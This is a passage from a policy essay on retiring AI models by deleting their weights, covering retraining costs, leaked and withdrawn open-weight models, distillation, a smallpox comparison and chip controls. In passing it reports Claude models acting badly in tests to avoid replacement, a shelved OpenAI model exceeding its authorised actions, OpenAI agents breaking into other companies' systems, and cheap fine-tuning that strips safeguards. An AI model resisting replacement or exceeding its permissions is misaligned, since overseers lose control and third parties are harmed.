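Similar orders followed. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without parental permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial-recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the European Data Protection Board has emphasised that national authorities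 in Europe may order a company to retrain a model if it used personal data unlawfully.

These cases show that a company can be made to promise deletion, but a retirement scheme would need more than that. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have had, so it left Everalbum free to train another facial-recognition model on lawful data. A scheme that paid to remove a dangerous ability would achieve nothing if the developer deleted a model and then lawfully trained a replacement. A voluntary scheme would also lack the FTC's powers, although a seller could agree to interviews and searches as a condition of payment.

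### Training the model again

If a company deletes a model's weights but keeps its data and code, the time it needs to retrain the model depends on the company's chips and on how quickly training methods improve.

Suppose training the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP. By the arithmetic in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 1,000 H100s would need about 117 days to repeat it, which would cost about $9.2 million at September's rent of $3.28 per chip-hour. If the FLOP needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the company would need only 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two years later. The same chips would finish in 13 days, for about $1 million.

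The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their data covered models from 2012 to 2023, so the rate may have changed since. The table shows what each rate would mean two years after deletion.

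| Compute needed halves every | Equivalent fall per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 36 days | $2.8 million |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 days | $1.2 million |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4 days | $0.3 million |

These figures cover only one successful training run, not salaries, failed attempts, or the cost of collecting data and finding the better methods. The run is also expensive for the largest models. A model that took 10²⁷ FLOP would need 100,000 H100s for 117 days, at a rental cost of about $920 million. After two years of threefold annual improvement, it would still cost about $100 million.

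Deleting the weights does little to stop a rich developer that changes its mind, since the developer can train the model again. Deletion protects better against theft, because a thief could run stolen weights on rented chips but couldn't repeat the training without the data, the code and far more compute. Deleting a dangerous model removes the risk of theft at once, provided the developer hasn't already trained an equally dangerous replacement.

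The developer could also delete the training data and the code. This would slow down any attempt to remake the model, but much of the data is usually on the public internet, and the engineers would remember the main ideas. Retiring chips would slow it down more. A company with 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a day, but with only 1,000 it would need almost four months.

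### A shelved model

A company can cancel a model without deleting its weights. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept the public from using it and may well have been the right decision, but it didn't retire the model. OpenAI isn't known to have deleted the weights. If it still has them, it can study what went wrong, train the model further, use it internally or release it later.

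A shelved model might be relatively cheap to retire, because the company that owns it has already given up the income from customers. The price could still be high if the company planned to build its next model from the same weights. If the company would never have used the model again, paying for its deletion would only remove the risk that someone steals the weights or the company changes its mind.

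### Reasons to keep the weights

Some developers don't want to delete their models at any price. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of models that it releases or uses heavily inside the company. It said that researchers can learn from old models, that some users are attached to them, and that the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hoped that models would have less reason to do so if replacement didn't mean deletion. It would break its promise if it deleted these models in return for payment from a retirement scheme.

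The weights may also be evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems this summer, investigators wanted to know why the agents had acted as they did. Logs record what a model did once, but with the weights, researchers can repeat the situation, change one detail and see whether the model does the same thing again. They can also test new methods of detecting hidden flaws on a model whose flaws they already know. A retrained model would be a poor substitute, because it could have similar abilities but different flaws.

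The law sometimes requires preservation too. A US company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. Weights could be relevant if the dispute was about what a model had memorised. Government agencies have their own records rules, and Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise system owners to check with the responsible officials before erasing anything. A retirement scheme would need to make the same check, and some deletions would have to wait for years.

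A compromise is to encrypt the last copy and divide the key among several trustees. If any three of five trustees can rebuild the key, investigators could still get access after two lost their parts, but deleting the model would require three to destroy theirs. If rebuilding the key takes all five parts, a single trustee can delete the model by destroying one. Usually, one holder can keep a model in existence by refusing to delete it. This arrangement removes that problem, but one careless trustee could destroy the evidence. Until enough parts are gone, the model is only stored, not deleted, and the arrangement protects nobody if an unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.

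## Weights that have been released or copied

Once a developer has released a model's weights, or someone has leaked them, the fifth premise depends on people the developer can't list. If 1,000 people have a copy and 99 per cent of them delete it, ten copies remain, and each holder can make more for free. If everyone with a copy gives one to a new person each day, there will be 1,280 copies after a week.

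Popular models have far more holders than that. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, reports that Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, had passed a billion downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face by January 2026. Downloads overstate the number of holders, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same file. But if even one download in 1,000 left a lasting copy, people hold a million copies of Qwen models. A scheme that persuaded holders to delete 99.99 per cent of these copies would leave 100.

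Paying people to delete a model is pointless while it is still on a public website. Someone could delete their copy, collect the money and download the model again, or make 100 copies and ask to be paid for each. People who sell their chips have to pay for replacements. For a model that is still public, a scheme could only ask people to delete their copies on moral grounds, or pay the few companies that host the model to take it down.

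### Leaks and withdrawals since 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models that it would share only with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta had GitHub, a site for sharing code, take down a tool for fetching the files, but the copies kept circulating. Within days, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. In July, Meta dropped most of the restrictions and let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

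In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The model remained available because several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A cloud company had also begun offering it to customers, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

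On 29 August 2024, the company Runway removed an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images, and its training database had contained links to suspected images of child abuse. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway said the removal was a planned retirement of unmaintained models, though a researcher had asked the company about the model days before.

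People who archived the model identify it as version 1.5, and it is still easy to get. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* lists a copy that was online within nine days of the removal. In November 2025 the counter beside it, which normally shows recent downloads, read 2.36 million. By then the model was three years old and, according to the archive page *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, several major generations out of date. Another copy, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026.

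In a second case, Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The tool turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced in *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used the tool in ways the company hadn't intended, and that the company had removed the code for generating speech. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, marks the larger model's weights as disabled but still links to the smaller model.

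The larger model survived because a volunteer had uploaded a copy on 4 September. According to *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers the same weights, Microsoft withdrew the model the next day, but another volunteer's log dates the removal to the 4th. Almost a year later, the weights were still available from a community account on Hugging Face.

Banning models in bulk has had the same result. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

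Copies stayed available in all these cases, but journalists and archivists mostly notice models that many people want. A model that 20 people downloaded may well disappear when its owner deletes it, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. So asking owners to withdraw obscure models might work better than these examples suggest. But a scheme would mostly be concerned with powerful models, which tend to be popular.

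### What withdrawal can still change

Withdrawing a model could make it harder to find, but the effect was tiny for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In July 2025 the Hugging Face user aki0327 reported that Runway's page for the model returned an error, and another user replied with the address of a copy.

Hosting companies have more influence over released weights than the original developer does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. If it refused every copy of a model, many people would never find one. It sometimes removes models. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* mentions the removal of a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that broke Hugging Face's content rules. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. But changing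 a single weight changes the hash, so a filter that only checks hashes is easy to evade.

People who can't use Hugging Face can turn to file-sharing. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through links advertised as ones that "can never be taken down". A shared file does disappear if everyone who has it goes offline, but one person with a spare drive is enough to keep it available.

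Talk of removing models can also lead people to make more copies. Qazinform reports that after Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, some bloggers urged people to download their favourite models in case the site closed. One suggested saving models that were too large for people's current computers. Hugging Face and Nvidia both say the site will stay open. A government deletion scheme announced months ahead would probably have the same effect. Saving a model is easier than buying chips in the hope of a buyback, because it takes only disk space rather than thousands of dollars.

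Volunteers may keep improving a model after its developer withdraws it and stops work on it. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which Eric Bezzam contributed, adapts the larger VibeVoice model for the popular Transformers software library. The page explains how to clone a voice from a recording and how to train the model further. The withdrawn model may now be easier to use than when Microsoft released it.

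A developer can do more by not releasing its next model. Alibaba began keeping its best models closed in September 2025, apparently to earn more from its cloud business, but its older weights are still online. People who use those weights will gradually fall behind unless another company releases something better. Such a release is quite likely, since open-weight models were only 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *Beyond the Binary*.

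Withdrawing a model affects lawful commercial use only if the licence allows it to. Meta licensed the first LLaMA for non-commercial research, so a company that built a product on the leaked weights risked a lawsuit. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. Microsoft can stop distributing VibeVoice, but it would struggle to argue that the volunteers who rely on that licence to share it must stop too.

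Many holders also have good reasons to keep their copies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems this summer, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, because the safeguards on leading closed models treated the work as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit such models. The companies accepted that the models carry real risks but argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. A company that believes this is unlikely to delete its copies voluntarily.

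### Models made from other models

Even if every holder deleted the original weights, models derived from them could preserve what the original model had learned. Developers had made 113,000 variants of Qwen by early 2026, according to Jordamøn. Many were fine-tuned, or trained a little further for a particular purpose. Others were compressed to run on cheaper machines. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, for example, stores the larger VibeVoice model at about one byte per weight.

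A third kind learns from another model's answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. The researchers closed their public demonstration about a week later, partly because of safety concerns, but left the examples and code online. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Those six would retain some of R1's reasoning ability even if every copy of R1 disappeared.

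A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, so a scheme's designers would have to decide how much ability to leave in circulation. Testing candidate models is feasible. If each of Qwen's 113,000 variants took an hour to test, 1,000 machines could finish in five days. But testers can examine only published variants, and they can't make the holders delete anything.

The availability of the base model also matters. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Even if every copy of WizardLM-2 had disappeared, someone with suitable training examples could have made a similar model from Mixtral, using far less compute than training one from scratch.

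### Smallpox and rinderpest

Viruses also copy themselves, yet governments have come close to collecting every laboratory stock of smallpox. In the mid-1970s, as doctors were eliminating the last cases, about 75 laboratories told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they had the virus. The WHO asked them to destroy it or send it to a few approved centres. It couldn't force them, but most had little use for the virus and good reason to fear it. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. By the mid-1980s only two official stocks remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The American collection has about 450 samples, and the Russian one, now in Siberia, has about 120.

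The apparent 97 per cent participation by laboratories, with the rest under guard, did not account for all the virus. In 2014, workers clearing a government storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, at least two of which still contained live virus. Nobody had hidden them, so the laboratory could have answered every survey honestly and still been wrong. The Soviet Union, one of the two official holders, also had a secret programme to make smallpox weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped run it and later moved to the United States, claimed that it had produced tonnes of the virus.

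A virus's genetic sequence can survive on record after laboratories destroy their samples, as happened with rinderpest, a cattle disease. Countries had eradicated the disease by 2011, but a later survey by Guillaume Fournié and colleagues found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries still had stocks of the virus. Britain's Pirbright Institute recorded the genetic sequences of its more than 3,000 samples before destroying them, and it destroyed the last in 2019. A few approved laboratories elsewhere still keep the virus.

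Scientists can rebuild some viruses from their sequences. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Destroying a virus but keeping its sequence is therefore like deleting a model's weights but keeping the data and code used to train it.

Model weights are harder to collect than viruses in most respects. Storing viruses takes freezers and trained staff, and moving them is dangerous. A model can fit on a portable drive, and sending it over the internet produces a perfect copy. The WHO dealt with dozens of professional laboratories, most of which it could identify, but nobody has a list of the people who downloaded Stable Diffusion. The laboratories also believed the virus was dangerous, while most people with an open-weight model find it useful and see no reason to fear it.

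The comparison is most encouraging when only a few organisations have a model and all of them fear it. If a developer had shared weights with 20 laboratories and then found that the model could help design a pathogen, an appeal like the WHO's might persuade nearly all of them to delete their copies. The model could still be restored from a single forgotten backup.

### Controlling the chips instead

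If copies survive, governments can still keep people from training the models much further by controlling large groups of chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so people could still use the copies. The *backups* account on Hugging Face, which keeps copies of other people's models, includes a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up about 340 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, which leaves plenty of room for the calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which they calculate would take the same server about 16 years.

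The table compares four tasks. The figure for further training uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text.

| Task | Equipment | Time | Treatment in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 52 seconds of speech with compressed VibeVoice | One gaming graphics card | About 9 seconds | Too small to monitor |
| Run compressed DeepSeek-R1 | Eight H100s | Starts answering within seconds | Below the limit of 16 chips |
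| Train a 70-billion-weight model further on 100 million tokens (4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | Eight H100s | An hour or two | Far below the 10²² FLOP that would need approval |
| Train DeepSeek-R1 from the start (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Eight H100s | About 16 years | Prohibited |

The third row matters because a modest amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* describes this as cheap and easy, and warns that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident. So the treaty might prevent people from making a released model much more capable, but it would be unlikely to stop them from removing its safeguards.

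Controlling chips limits how many copies of a large model can run at once. Someone with one server can't run a million copies of DeepSeek-R1. This helps against harms that need huge amounts of computation, such as flooding the internet with convincing fake people, but barely helps if one conversation is enough to cause harm. It also helps less with small models. At the speed in the table, one gaming card could produce more than 130 hours of cloned speech a day with VibeVoice, more than even a busy fraudster would need.

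Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They argue that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They want to stop training before such a model exists. Their fallback therefore works for today's released models only if those models are fairly safe to run. If a developer releases one that isn't, inspectors would have to look for single servers instead of data centres.

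The limits on training would gradually weaken too. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods keep improving threefold a year, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors have to watch must shrink just as fast. A limit that starts at 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after about two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for also wanting to restrict AI research.

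Voluntary chip retirement would be even less effective at stopping people from running a released model. If owners gave up 99 per cent of a stock of 42 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 420,000 would be enough for more than 50,000 servers, each large enough to run DeepSeek-R1.
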